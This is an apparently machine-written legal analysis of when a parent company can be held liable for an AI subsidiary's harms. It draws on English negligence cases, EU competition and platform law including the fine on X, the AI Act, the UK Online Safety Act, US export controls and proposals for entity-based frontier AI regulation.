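Because Britain left the EU, an English parent facing a claim that began after 2020 can ask the court to pause the case by showing that another country's courts are clearly more appropriate. The court compares the case's links to each country, including where the events happened, where the witnesses and documents are, and which law applies. If the parent succeeds, the court normally pauses the case unless the claimants show a real risk that they would not get justice in the other country.

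*Limbu v Dyson Technology* (2024) was an early test of these rules. Migrant workers from Nepal and Bangladesh sued two English Dyson companies and one in Malaysia, alleging forced labor at a Malaysian company that made parts for Dyson. The High Court thought Malaysia was clearly the better place for the trial because the alleged abuse happened there and Malaysian law applied.

The Court of Appeal disagreed and let the case continue in England. Much of the conduct the workers blamed on Dyson had happened there, because their complaint was partly about how Dyson's English companies had managed the group's labor policies. The parties later settled without a trial. The workers' employer was an independent supplier, so the case also shows that a claimant may be able to argue for a duty of care without a parent-subsidiary relationship.

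If the invented group's Parent were in London instead of California, the victims could use it as an anchor defendant for a claim against Subsidiary. Parent would probably ask the court to send the case elsewhere, because the damage happened in California and the EU, where the courts can handle large cases. Its best argument for distinguishing *Limbu* would be that very little happened in England, but that would be hard to maintain if its London staff had approved the release. An English court would normally apply the law of the place where the damage occurred, so the victims might have to prove their claims under several countries' laws.

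Because Parent is in California, the victims can sue it there. That would not give California's courts power over Subsidiary, but this matters less if Parent owes its own duty of care, since the victims could then recover the full $2 billion from Parent alone.

### What the duty could look like in an AI group

In the original version of the invented group, Parent's engineers trained the model. An employer is normally liable for its employees' negligence at work, so the victims would have a fairly simple claim against Parent. The duty of care in *Chandler* and *Vedanta* matters more if Parent moves the engineers to Subsidiary's payroll and keeps only a veto over releases and a safety team that reviews models for the whole group.

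Parent's situation would still closely match the one in *Chandler*. Both companies develop AI, and the people who know most about its dangers work for Parent. If the safety team knew that Subsidiary had skipped the $20 million of testing, Parent also knew that Subsidiary's way of working was unsafe. If Subsidiary had no safety staff of its own, it would be relying on Parent.

The *Vedanta* routes also have close equivalents in AI development.

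| What the parent does | Example in an AI group | Fact that would weaken the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Takes over management of the activity | Parent's executives choose the training data and the release date | Subsidiary's managers make these decisions themselves |
| Gives advice on a particular risk | Parent's safety team reviews tests for hacking ability | The incident involved a risk the team never reviewed |
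| Issues a flawed policy | The group's frontier AI framework requires no test for hacking ability | Subsidiary ignored the framework |
| Enforces its policies | Parent trains Subsidiary's staff and audits their tests | Parent only emails them the document |
| Claims publicly to supervise | Parent announces that its safety team checks every model in the group | The announcement says that each subsidiary does its own checks |

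A group may find it easiest to comply with California's and New York's laws by publishing one framework for all its companies. A claimant could then use that framework as evidence that Parent had taken responsibility for safety. But the laws don't require a group-wide framework, so Subsidiary could publish its own.

The veto is harder to assess because its effect depends on how Parent uses it. Every parent can stop its wholly owned subsidiary from releasing a product by replacing the directors, so an unused veto adds little to the control that comes with ownership. Parent's argument that it owes no duty is weaker if every release needs its approval and its staff read the test results before deciding, because Parent then makes the decision that exposes the public to the risk. If Parent tells the public that it reviews every release but approves models without looking, victims could use that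 false claim to argue that Parent owed them a duty.

American law has a similar rule, called *negligent undertaking*. A company that performs services for another may be liable to outsiders if it should recognize that the services are necessary to protect them and it performs them carelessly. Liability also requires that the carelessness increased the risk, that the company took over a duty the other company owed to the outsiders, or that someone relied on its work.

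The California Supreme Court applied this rule to a shareholder in *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998). Dow Chemical owned half of Dow Corning, a maker of silicone breast implants, and had researched the toxicity of silicones for it. Women who said the implants had made them ill sued Dow Chemical, but the court held that it owed them no duty. The research was too general, and too far removed from the later decision to sell implants, for Dow Chemical to recognize it as necessary to protect patients. Parent could use this ruling if it had published research or supplied a general training method, but the ruling would help much less if Parent's team had reviewed the model that caused the damage.

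Budget cuts can also make a parent liable in some states. In *Forsythe v. Clark USA* (2007), a refinery fire had killed two workers, and their families said the parent's spending limits had left the plant unsafe. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a parent can be liable if it imposes a budget that disregards its subsidiary's interests and discretion, and injuries are a foreseeable result. If Parent had refused Subsidiary the $20 million for testing, the victims could make a similar argument, though California's courts would not have to accept it.

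### Foreseeing the harm and proving its cause

A company is not negligent if it had no reason to expect harm. English and American courts generally ask whether the company could have foreseen the type of harm, rather than the exact sequence of events. An AI developer that has written a framework about cyberattacks will struggle to claim that it never considered one. That claim would be even harder to make if its managers had estimated a 3 percent chance of the incident, as Parent's might have done.

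This gives companies a reason not to write such estimates down, but ignorance is only a partial defense, because the duty also covers what the parent should have known. BHP lost partly because the judge thought it should have noticed problems that good dam management would have revealed. AI developers have a better argument than BHP had when a model does something that no existing test would have detected. Experts may also disagree about which tests a careful AI developer should run, whereas dam engineering has established standards.

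The victims must also prove that Parent's carelessness caused their losses, usually by showing that this is more likely than not. In the invented case, testing would have cut the chance of the incident from 3 percent to 1 percent, so it would have prevented two in three incidents. If a court accepted those figures, the victims would succeed on this point. If testing would have cut the chance only to 2 percent, it would have prevented one in three, and they could lose even though the testing would have been worth paying for.

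### Criminals, distant victims and harm that has not happened

The victims have a harder case if a criminal used the model to attack them. English law generally imposes no duty to stop other people from causing harm, but it makes exceptions, and the judges in *Chandler* relied on one. In *Dorset Yacht v Home Office* (1970), young offenders escaped from their supervisors and damaged yachts. The House of Lords held that the government could owe the owners a duty because it had control over the offenders.

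An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers has some control over its users because it can refuse requests and close accounts. It loses that control when it publishes the weights. The claimants would therefore have to argue that Parent's decision to publish released a dangerous tool when it could predict that criminals would use it. English judges have accepted that leaving something dangerous within reach of others can create a duty, but only in narrow circumstances.

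California's courts have been more willing to hold a company responsible for risks it creates through other people. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered a prize to the first listener to find its disc jockey, and two racing teenagers forced another driver off the road, killing him. The state's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station. Parent would reply that the station encouraged the race, while most AI developers forbid criminal use. That argument would be weaker if Parent's own tests had shown that users could easily remove the model's safeguards.

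If the model carried out the attack without human direction, no third party is involved. The harm is then more like a leak or a collapse than a crime, so the older cases fit better.

A large number of victims does not defeat a claim by itself, as the 600,000 claimants against BHP show. But those claimants lived or worked in places that a dam failure would predictably affect, just as Chandler worked beside an asbestos factory. A model that anyone can download might injure people anywhere. English courts require a close enough relationship between the defendant and the victim, which they call *proximity*, and Parent would say that it was no closer to the victims than to everyone else on the internet.

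California courts can refuse to recognize a duty of care, even when the harm is foreseeable, if the duty would create too many claims or burden useful activity too heavily. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that employers owed no duty to prevent workers from catching COVID-19 and infecting people at home. It thought the potential burden on employers, the courts and the community was too great.

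The type of loss may matter as much as the number of people. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses near a huge gas leak lost customers when thousands of residents moved away. The court rejected their negligence claims because the businesses had suffered no injury to people or property, and English law usually takes the same approach. A cyberattack could cause similar losses, such as sales companies miss while a supplier's systems are down. If these losses made up half of the $2 billion, Parent might owe only $1 billion even if it lost on every other point.

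Negligence also normally requires someone to have suffered harm. A court can sometimes order a company to prevent harm, as the Hague court did with the leak detection system, but that order followed earlier spills from a known pipeline. English judges usually want strong evidence that serious harm is imminent before making such an order. Before an AI incident, nobody knows who the victims will be, and outsiders rarely have the test results needed to convince a judge. The duty of care therefore protects people mostly by making a developer expect to pay damages if it causes harm.

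### Does the duty reward parents who look away?

A parent that stays out of its subsidiary's safety decisions is harder to sue. *Parent company liability for acts of subsidiaries*, by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, therefore recommends that parents supervise their subsidiaries but avoid directly controlling their operations. Brick Court Chambers notes that strong central oversight may make accidents less likely but lawsuits more likely to succeed. Bradshaw, a legal academic, warned after *Vedanta* that parents might stop reporting how much control they have unless the law requires them to check for risks across the group.

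The invented group shows how large this incentive could be. If the group skips testing and the incident happens, Parent's managers might think a court is 60 percent likely to make Parent pay the full $2 billion, and that otherwise the group would lose only Subsidiary's $50 million. With a 3 percent chance of an incident, skipping testing has an expected cost of $36.6 million. Testing costs $20 million, so it is cheaper if a court would accept it as reasonable care and the group would then owe nothing.

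Now suppose that Parent could cut its chance of being held liable to 10 percent by disbanding its safety team and no longer reviewing releases. The expected bill without testing would fall to $7.35 million. The group would save $12.65 million by giving up this oversight and not testing, while the public would face three times the risk. Under these assumptions, the duty gives the group a financial reason to test only if Parent's chance of being held liable stays above about 32 percent.

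The best reply is that Parent would lose something by stepping back. A frontier model may be the most valuable thing the group owns, and Parent would have to let someone else decide how to train it and when to release it. If that loss of control cost more than $12.65 million, about 0.2% of Parent's $6 billion in revenue, Parent would do better to stay involved and pay for the tests. A mining company can leave a distant site to local managers more easily than an AI company can leave its main product to people it doesn't supervise.

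A parent is not liable in negligence merely for overseeing its subsidiary. If it supervises with reasonable care, it has met its duty, even if an accident still happens. BSR's *How Companies Should Respond to the Vedanta Ruling*, from a sustainability consultancy, argues that a company will be better placed in court if it can show real work on its policies than if it ignored the problem. This is persuasive for a parent that is already deeply involved, but it gives a parent as passive as Renwick no reason to become more involved.

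Under strict liability, as in the Brazilian law that applied to BHP, careful supervision is no defense once a parent counts as a polluter, so a parent has more reason to avoid control. But Brazilian courts also consider who paid for the activity and who profited from it. If Parent disbanded its safety team but kept funding Subsidiary or benefiting from the model, it would still have trouble arguing that it had no connection to the risk.

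Courts can reduce a parent's incentive to avoid supervising its subsidiaries by looking at what the parent does in practice. Under *Okpabi*, a claimant can use internal documents to show that the parent's managers made the important decisions, even if the organization chart shows otherwise. A parent that cuts its safety team but still chooses the release date removes a protection for the public while keeping control that can make it liable. A duty that depends on involvement will still usually not cover a parent that really does leave everything to a poorly funded subsidiary. Some legislatures have responded by requiring large companies to check for risks in their subsidiaries whether or not they are involved in running them.

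## Laws that treat a corporate group as one company

A parent company's duty of care depends on what the parent did, and claimants can spend years finding that out. Some laws shorten the inquiry by defining the regulated party broadly enough to include the parent, so a regulator mostly has to prove ownership or control. The European Union has done this longest in competition law and has since extended it to privacy and online platforms. It is unclear whether the AI Act does the same.

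### Undertakings in EU competition law

EU competition law applies to *undertakings*, economic units that may consist of several companies. A parent and a subsidiary belong to the same undertaking if the parent has *decisive influence* over the subsidiary, meaning that the subsidiary follows the parent's instructions in all material respects instead of deciding for itself how to act in the market. If a subsidiary joins a cartel, the European Commission can make the parent jointly liable for the fine, which can reach 10 percent of the whole undertaking's worldwide annual sales.

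*Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2009) concerned several companies in the Dutch chemicals group Akzo Nobel that had joined a cartel in choline chloride, an animal feed additive. The Commission fined them about €21 million and made the group's top company jointly liable, although that company had not taken part itself. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld the decision. If a parent owns all of a subsidiary's shares, the court presumes that it has decisive influence over the subsidiary. The Commission then has to prove only the ownership, unless the parent produces evidence that the subsidiary acted independently, which parents rarely manage to do.

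A parent company can remain liable for a subsidiary's conduct after selling some of its shares in it. Goldman Sachs, through its private equity funds, owned the cable maker Prysmian for part of the time it belonged to a cartel. The funds soon sold some of their shares but kept all the voting rights for a time. In *Goldman Sachs v Commission* (2021), the court applied the same presumption to that period and left the bank jointly liable for about €37 million.

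Neither case involved an abuse of the corporate form. The asbestos victims in *Adams v Cape* had also argued that a corporate group was one economic unit, but the English court rejected the argument. The EU court could accept it because the EU treaties forbid cartels between "undertakings," and the court was interpreting that word. The UK Supreme Court did much the same with the property tax in *Hurstwood*. A legislature can get the same result for AI by choosing a word that covers the whole group.

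Parent would almost certainly be liable under this test, since it owns all of Subsidiary and its own engineers trained the model. Disbanding its safety team might help Parent avoid liability under a duty of care, but it would help very little here, because the presumption rests on Parent's ownership of the shares and not on how closely it supervises Subsidiary. Critics usually object that a parent with an excellent compliance program is as liable as a careless one. Defenders usually answer that the parent takes the profits and can replace the subsidiary's managers, so it is the right party to oversee their conduct.

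*Sumal v Mercedes Benz Trucks España* (2021) extended liability in the other direction, from parent to subsidiary. The Commission had fined the German company Daimler over a truck cartel. Sumal, a Spanish firm that had bought two trucks, sued Daimler's Spanish subsidiary for about €22,000. The court allowed such claims if parent and subsidiary form one undertaking and the subsidiary's business has a specific link to the infringement, for example because it sells the products that the cartel overpriced.

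*Sumal* concerns damages for breaches of competition law, so it does not help the victims in the invented case. If a similar rule covered AI accidents, and Parent had a German subsidiary that sold subscriptions to the model, European victims could sue that subsidiary close to home, but not a sister company that made satellites.

### Group turnover in privacy fines

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) caps fines for the most serious violations at €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Its preamble refers to the competition-law meaning of "undertaking," and the Court of Justice has had to decide how much of competition law therefore applies to GDPR fines.

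*Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) concerned a fine of about €14.5 million that Berlin's data protection authority imposed on a property company for keeping tenants' personal data longer than it needed to. The court held that the maximum fine depends on the turnover of the whole undertaking, but that the concept of an undertaking has no bearing on which company an authority may fine. That depends on which company was the *controller*, the one that decided why and how to use the data.

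*ILVA* (2025) concerned a Danish furniture chain that belonged to a larger retail group and had failed to delete data on at least 350,000 former customers. Prosecutors wanted a fine of 1.5 million kroner, but the trial court imposed 100,000, partly because it looked only at the chain's own turnover. The Court of Justice held that the group's turnover sets the maximum fine, and that a court choosing the actual fine should consider what the undertaking as a whole can afford.

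In competition law, the undertaking determines both who pays a fine and how large it is, while in privacy law it determines only the size. Under privacy law, an authority could therefore impose a fine large enough to deter Parent and still collect no more than Subsidiary's $50 million.

### The fine on X

The Commission made a bolder attempt to reach a platform's owners in December 2025, when it fined the social network X €120 million. This was the first penalty under the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law whose duties fall on the "provider" of an online service. The Commission found that X had sold blue checkmarks that misled users about whose identity it had verified, kept an unreliable archive of its advertisements and obstructed researchers who wanted its public data (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*).

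The Commission did not publish its reasoning. A US House committee released the document in January, according to Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) makes four parties jointly and severally liable:

- X Internet Unlimited Company, the Irish company that operates X in the EU
- X Holdings Corp., which owned the Irish company through a chain of subsidiaries
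- X.AI Holdings Corp., which had owned X Holdings since March 2025
- Elon Musk, personally, as the individual who ultimately controlled the group

The DSA does not define "provider," so the Commission interpreted it in light of the law's purpose. A subsidiary that operates a website may be unable to change its design without its parent's agreement, so duties that bind only the subsidiary might achieve nothing. The Commission concluded that the provider is the economic unit that offers the service, including any controlling shareholder. It applied the *Akzo* presumption to the companies, and for Musk it relied on his power over them and his own posts announcing the new checkmarks and changes to the data service that researchers used.

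X's main objections were that the DSA deliberately uses "provider" instead of "undertaking," that the Commission had addressed its earlier decision designating X as a very large platform only to the Irish company, and that *Sumal* requires a specific link between a company's business and the infringement.

The Commission had a good answer on *Sumal*, because the link matters when liability passes down to a subsidiary, whereas *Akzo* required no link to hold a parent liable. The Commission cited *Skanska*, which fits less well because it concerned companies that had taken over cartel members' businesses. Its answer on the wording is weaker, because it dismissed "undertaking" as a term specific to competition law but then used the test of decisive influence, which also comes from competition law.

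This is a milder use of the theory than fining a passive owner would be, because Musk had announced the checkmark policy himself. Including X.AI Holdings is harder to justify. The infringements lasted at least 27 months and it owned X for only about eight of them, yet it is liable for the whole fine. In its lawsuit, summarized in EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), the company objects to being penalized for a period before it existed and says the Commission never properly notified it of the objections against it.

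Its broadest argument is that holding one company liable for another's conduct, when nobody has misused the corporate form, violates property rights and the presumption of innocence. This argument may be too broad, because it would also undermine *Akzo*. The narrower version is better. If group liability is an exception to separate legal personality, a court might reasonably expect the legislature to create it explicitly, and the word "provider" does not obviously do that.

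### Why the fine left out Musk's other companies

The DSA limits each fine to 6 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover. For this limit, the law uses a concept from competition law, defining turnover by reference to an "undertaking" in the EU's merger rules. In 2024 the Commission took the view that the provider of X included everything Musk controlled, including SpaceX, the Boring Company and Neuralink. The final decision did not address or fine those three companies, but it still based the cap on the turnover of the whole economic unit under Musk.

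The Commission had asked X for the turnover of the wider group, but X supplied only that of X Holdings. The Commission did not need the missing figures because the fines came to less than 6 percent of X Holdings' turnover alone. The published decision redacts that turnover, but it must have been at least €2 billion for fines totaling €120 million to fit under the 6 percent ceiling. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) reported that the fine was lower than expected and not based on the revenues of Musk's other businesses.

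In *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), the US Department of Justice nevertheless accuses the Commission of ignoring the corporate veil and drawing in unrelated American companies. That is a fair complaint about how the Commission defined the maximum fine, but it overstates the penalty's reach, because SpaceX, Neuralink and the Boring Company owe none of it. The EU's General Court could probably decide the case without ruling on whether SpaceX's sales can raise X's maximum fine.

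The Commission could apply the same reasoning if it fined X for conduct after SpaceX's purchase in February 2026. It could then presume that SpaceX had decisive influence over X and hold SpaceX liable for the fine too.

Musk, X.AI Holdings, and the other two companies together brought three separate actions, which the General Court registered on February 16 (Brandstätter and Crofts (2026), in *X challenges €120m Digital Services Act fine at EU court*). The United States applied on September 24 to support Musk and the two X companies. A Commission spokesperson responded that the Commission had "a lot of evidence" and would defend the fine in court (Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The General Court often takes two years or more to reach a judgment. Until then, the parties must either pay the fine provisionally or provide a financial guarantee, and the Commission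 has for now accepted X's plans to change its service, as dpa-AFX's *EU-Verfahren* (2026) reported in July.

Ethical Capital Partners, which invests in the company behind Pornhub, has raised much the same issue in challenging the Commission's decision to add it to a DSA case. It argues that the Commission wrongly relied on ideas from competition law to treat it as a provider, according to MLex's *Pornhub investor's challenge to EU digital law proceedings published* (2026). A ruling for the owners in either dispute would make it harder for the Commission to reach an AI developer's parent under the AI Act, whose wording gives the Commission less support for doing so.

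### Does the AI Act count Parent's revenue?

Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII* reproduces Article 99 of the AI Act, under which national authorities can fine companies for most breaches up to €15 million or, "if the offender is an undertaking," 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The rule on banned uses of AI contains the same phrase, with limits of €35 million and 7 percent.

Article 101 covers the developers of general-purpose models, including frontier models, and only the Commission can apply it. The amounts are again €15 million and 3 percent. But the official text, in the European Commission's *Article 101*, applies the percentage to the providers' own turnover ("their annual total worldwide turnover") and does not use the word "undertaking."

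A developer would argue that legislators deliberately left "undertaking" out of Article 101, since they used it in Article 99. It could add that the GDPR and the DSA each explain how to count a group's turnover, but the AI Act does not. The AI Act also defines "provider," which the DSA does not. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 101*, a provider can be an individual, a company, a public agency or some "other body," and it must develop a model, or have one developed, and sell or release it under its own name or trademark. Those words describe one company more naturally than a group.

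The Commission would reply that Article 101 requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive." The GDPR uses the same words, and the court relied on them in *ILVA* when it told judges to consider what the whole group could afford. A narrow reading would also have an odd result. A company selling a flawed hiring tool would face a fine limit based on its group's revenue, while a frontier developer, whose mistakes could do far more damage, could avoid a group-based limit by using a subsidiary with no sales.

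The Commission therefore has a reasonable case for counting group turnover, though a court could accept or reject it. Its case for making Parent pay as part of Subsidiary's economic unit is weaker, because the Commission would have to stretch "other body" to mean several companies at once.

Parent could still be a provider itself. If it had Subsidiary develop the model and then released the model under Parent's trademark, the definition would fit Parent quite well. Which company bears the obligation could then depend on the brand name, and Parent could try to stay outside the definition by letting Subsidiary publish the weights under Subsidiary's own name.

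Suppose skipping the $20 million of testing would itself break the AI Act, and the Commission would impose the maximum fine. Three percent of Parent's $6 billion is $180 million, while €15 million is about $17 million.

| Reading of the AI Act | Highest fine | Most the group would pay | Testing saves money if the chance of a fine exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary alone is liable, and only its own turnover counts | $17 million | $17 million | No chance is high enough |
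| Subsidiary alone is liable, and Parent's turnover counts | $180 million | $50 million | 40 percent |
| Parent is liable too, and its turnover counts | $180 million | $180 million | 11 percent |

On the narrowest reading, the group would save money by skipping the tests even if it were certain to be fined. Counting Parent's turnover raises the fine, but most of it would be uncollectible if Parent did not have to pay. The table leaves out damages, harm to the group's reputation and orders to change the product, any of which could make testing worthwhile at a lower probability of a fine. It also uses the maximum fine, which is probably higher than a real fine would be. The Commission fined X well below the DSA's ceiling, partly because it treated the novelty of the law as a mitigating factor, and it might well do the same in its first cases under the AI Act.

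The Commission could have settled some of this in its procedural rules for fining model developers, which took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. But those rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), refer to fining "a specific provider" and don't cover parent companies or how to count turnover. They give the provider at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. If the Commission hopes to collect from Parent, it would be wise to send Parent those findings at the start, to avoid the complaint that X.AI Holdings is now making. The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct ends, so it has some time to work out who controlled what.

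One of the Commission's powers under these rules depends much less on which company in the group has money. If there is a risk of serious damage, the Commission can order urgent interim measures against a provider before it opens a case, including keeping a model off the EU market. For a group that sells access to its model in Europe, losing those sales could hurt more than a fine limited to €15 million. The order would do little about weights already published.

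### Joint liability under the UK's Online Safety Act

The British Parliament avoided much of the uncertainty over X by writing group liability into the Online Safety Act 2023. Ofcom, the regulator, can make a provider's parent, subsidiary or sister company, or an individual who controls the provider, jointly liable with it. The Act takes its definition of a parent from company law, which covers anyone who holds most of the votes, can appoint most of the directors or actually exercises a dominant influence.

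The maximum penalty is £18 million or 10 percent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. If Ofcom holds several companies in a group jointly liable, it can base the percentage on the group's revenue. For the invented group, that would raise the limit from £18 million to $600 million, and Parent would owe the money too. Parent could dispute whether it should be included, but it would struggle to argue that the law did not allow Ofcom to include it.

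However, Ofcom decides in each case whether to impose joint liability, so ownership alone does not create it. An understaffed regulator may prefer a simple case against one company to a harder one against five. The Act mainly regulates search engines and services on which users share content, so publishing a model's weights would not normally bring Subsidiary within it. The Act is more useful as a template for an AI law than as a way to reach AI developers now.

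Liability for controlling individuals is the most disputed part of this approach. A founder who risks only a company's money may gamble with it, and the threat of a personal fine discourages that. But it also gives founders a reason to divide control among several people, no one of whom could be sure of stopping a dangerous release.

### Ownership tests in US export controls

US export controls also consider ownership, to stop restricted foreign companies from buying American technology through subsidiaries. Under these controls, ownership helps determine who may receive something rather than who must pay for harm, but companies can try to get around both kinds of rule by using subsidiaries.

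Since 2023, the rules on advanced AI chips have used a *headquarters test*. An exporter needs a license to sell the chips to any company that is headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the buyer is located. A Singapore company with a parent in Beijing counts as Chinese under this test. The test is easy to apply, but it also covers harmless subsidiaries, and a group can sometimes escape it by moving its top company to another country.

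The US Commerce Department also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a license to buy American goods. For years, a listed company's legally separate subsidiaries could usually keep buying without a license unless they were listed too. In September 2025 the department issued the *affiliates rule*, which extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed companies. The rule adds their stakes together, so two listed companies with 25 percent each would reach the threshold.

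An exporter can apply a 50 percent rule without guessing who controls a company. A listed company can also work out exactly how many shares to sell to avoid the rule. The department tried to limit this by treating a large minority stake as a warning sign that requires further checks, but the rule did not automatically restrict a company with a 49 percent listed owner.

The rule had been in force for about six weeks when the department suspended it for a year as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to run until November 9, 2026, and the rule would return the next day unless the government extended the pause. A company planning its structure around the rule therefore has to follow trade negotiations as well as the legal text.

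Even a permanent affiliates rule would leave a gap for AI, because a customer can use a model over the internet without receiving any chips or weights. The Financial Times found that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) explains that this was legal. All three parents are on a Pentagon list of companies with likely ties to China's military, but that list restricts the Pentagon's own purchasing, and export controls on AI services did not extend to the subsidiaries.

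The developers decided for themselves and made different choices. Google allows its services in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that forbid *distillation*, the practice of training a rival model on another model's output. OpenAI accepts some Chinese-owned customers in places where it thinks it can enforce its safeguards. Anthropic adopted its own ownership test in September 2025, refusing customers that are more than half owned by companies based in China or other unsupported countries.

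An ownership test works only if the seller knows who the buyer is. Anthropic told a Senate committee in June 2026 that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges to distill its Claude models. A statutory ownership threshold would not have stopped customers who lied about who they were. The Atlantic Council suggests that AI companies and resellers should have to identify their customers' ultimate owners, and that officials should also track individuals who reappear at new companies. It cites the spyware industry, in which vendors such as Israel's QuaDream set up foreign subsidiaries to get around export restrictions at home.

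The equivalent for safety duties would be a rule that any company owning at least half of a frontier developer shares its obligations. The rule would cover Parent without any dispute over undertakings or trademarks, but Parent might sell 51 percent of Subsidiary to avoid it.

### Influence without control

Suppose Parent sold 51 percent of Subsidiary to outside investors. It might keep the right to appoint most of the directors, or give that up and rely on a contract to supply all of Subsidiary's chips. The tests would treat these arrangements differently. The last row assumes that Parent is on the US Entity List.

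| Test | Parent has 49 percent and appoints most directors | Parent has 49 percent and supplies the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive influence in EU competition law | Probably met, but the Commission loses its presumption | Met only if Subsidiary in practice followed Parent's instructions |
| Turnover under the EU merger rules, which the DSA uses | Parent's turnover counts | Parent's turnover does not count unless it has the right to manage Subsidiary |
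| Parent company under the UK's Online Safety Act | Met | Met only if Parent actually exercises a dominant influence |
| US affiliates rule | Not met | Not met |

The EU merger rules would treat the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's for-profit business as connected because the Foundation can appoint the business's directors. Microsoft's stake in the business is about 27 percent, slightly larger than the Foundation's, but the rules would not treat Microsoft as connected because it lacks that power.

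In a merger review, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy through its investment, its informal access to governance, its exclusive license to OpenAI's intellectual property and its role as exclusive supplier of computing power. It concluded that this influence fell short of control (Vaithyanathan 2026, *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*). The authority gave weight to OpenAI's growing independence, since the company had found other investors and other sources of chips. Microsoft's rights over OpenAI's computing shrank further in October 2025, but its investment became a disclosed shareholding.

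Since late 2023, competition authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed eight deals between leading AI developers and large technology companies, and found nearly all of them outside merger law. Brazil made an exception for Microsoft's deal with the start-up Inflection, ordering a review because the deal resembled an ordinary acquisition in substance. It did so under a discretionary power that does not depend on the usual revenue thresholds.

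These findings show how much influence a company can acquire over a frontier developer before meeting a test based on control. They don't establish who would owe a safety duty, because merger law protects competition. Vaithyanathan argues for looking at accumulated dependence, but accepts that a wider test could cover ordinary investment.

Treating separate companies as one could do more harm in safety law than in merger review. A merger review delays a deal, whereas joint liability for a $2 billion incident could bankrupt an investor. An investor with a 27 percent stake and no veto may be unable to stop a release, so making it liable would mostly discourage investment. A supplier that could cut off chips during a training run has more power to prevent harm, and lawmakers could reasonably impose a duty on it for that reason, whatever its stake in the developer. Until they do, victims would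 have to rely on claims about the supplier's own conduct, such as those that survived against Google in *Garcia*.

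## Laws that place safety duties on the parent company

Lawmakers can avoid much of the argument over attribution by placing a duty directly on the parent company. The parent then breaks the law if it fails to look for dangers in its group or fails to stop one. Nobody has to prove that it ran the subsidiary's operations or that the two companies were really one. Such proposals for frontier AI are recent, but banks, French companies, and firms that do business in Britain already have duties of this type. OpenAI's nonprofit parent took on a similar duty in 2025 in an agreement with state officials.

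### Regulating the firm instead of the model

California's and New York's frontier AI laws impose duties on a company only once it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should base duties on the company rather than the model. They think the amount of computing used in training is a poor proxy for danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, beat many larger models at coding, though its training almost certainly used less computing than the threshold. Computing is also hard to measure, since a regulator has to decide whether to count failed training runs or the work of generating training data. And some dangers aren't tied to a particular model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful algorithm, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems.

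Their sample statute covers any "individual or entity" that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is an illustration. They expect the companies at the frontier, and their budgets, to change more slowly than the models, so lawmakers would have to revise this test less often than one based on models. A high threshold would also exempt start-ups.

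Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on what covered companies should have to do, partly because they may disagree with each other. The lightest rules would require regular disclosures about new capabilities and the tests a developer has run. Stricter rules might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or outside auditors for the riskiest decisions. Under the strictest, regulators would license and continuously inspect AI developers as they do nuclear plants.

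*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system in which private bodies authorized by the government would certify developers that opt in. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. Such a law would have to specify whether a subsidiary's certificate also protects its parent. If the parent were protected, victims of a criminal who used the model could lose their claims against both companies.

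A spending test suits the invented group quite well, because Subsidiary has only $50 million and Parent paid for the training. But the sample wording does not count affiliates' spending together. If the group spent $500 million through each of three subsidiaries, none of them would be covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipated this objection and reply that the law has ways of dealing with such tricks, and that evasion would be obvious because only five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

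The four techniques they list are not equally useful. Veil piercing usually requires an abuse of the corporate form, and dividing research budgets sensibly is not an abuse. *Substantive consolidation*, in which a bankruptcy court pools the assets and debts of related companies, is rare. The *integrated enterprise* test in labor law is more promising because it depends on whether companies share management, operations, ownership and control over employment. The control tests in US banking law are also more promising, since owning 25 percent of a bank's voting shares is enough to count as control. A legislature would do better to write one of these tests into the statute, as California and New York did by counting affiliates' revenue, than to leave judges to detect evasion case by case.

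Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more that their approach would cover too little. If models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, a law aimed at a few rich companies would miss much of the danger. They argue that frontier firms would still need their own rules, but concede that they have no very good answer for everyone else. The sample statute would also leave a smaller gap. In the invented case, it would not apply if the whole group spent $900 million a year, even though the group had trained a model with three times the computing specified in the state laws.

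### France's vigilance law

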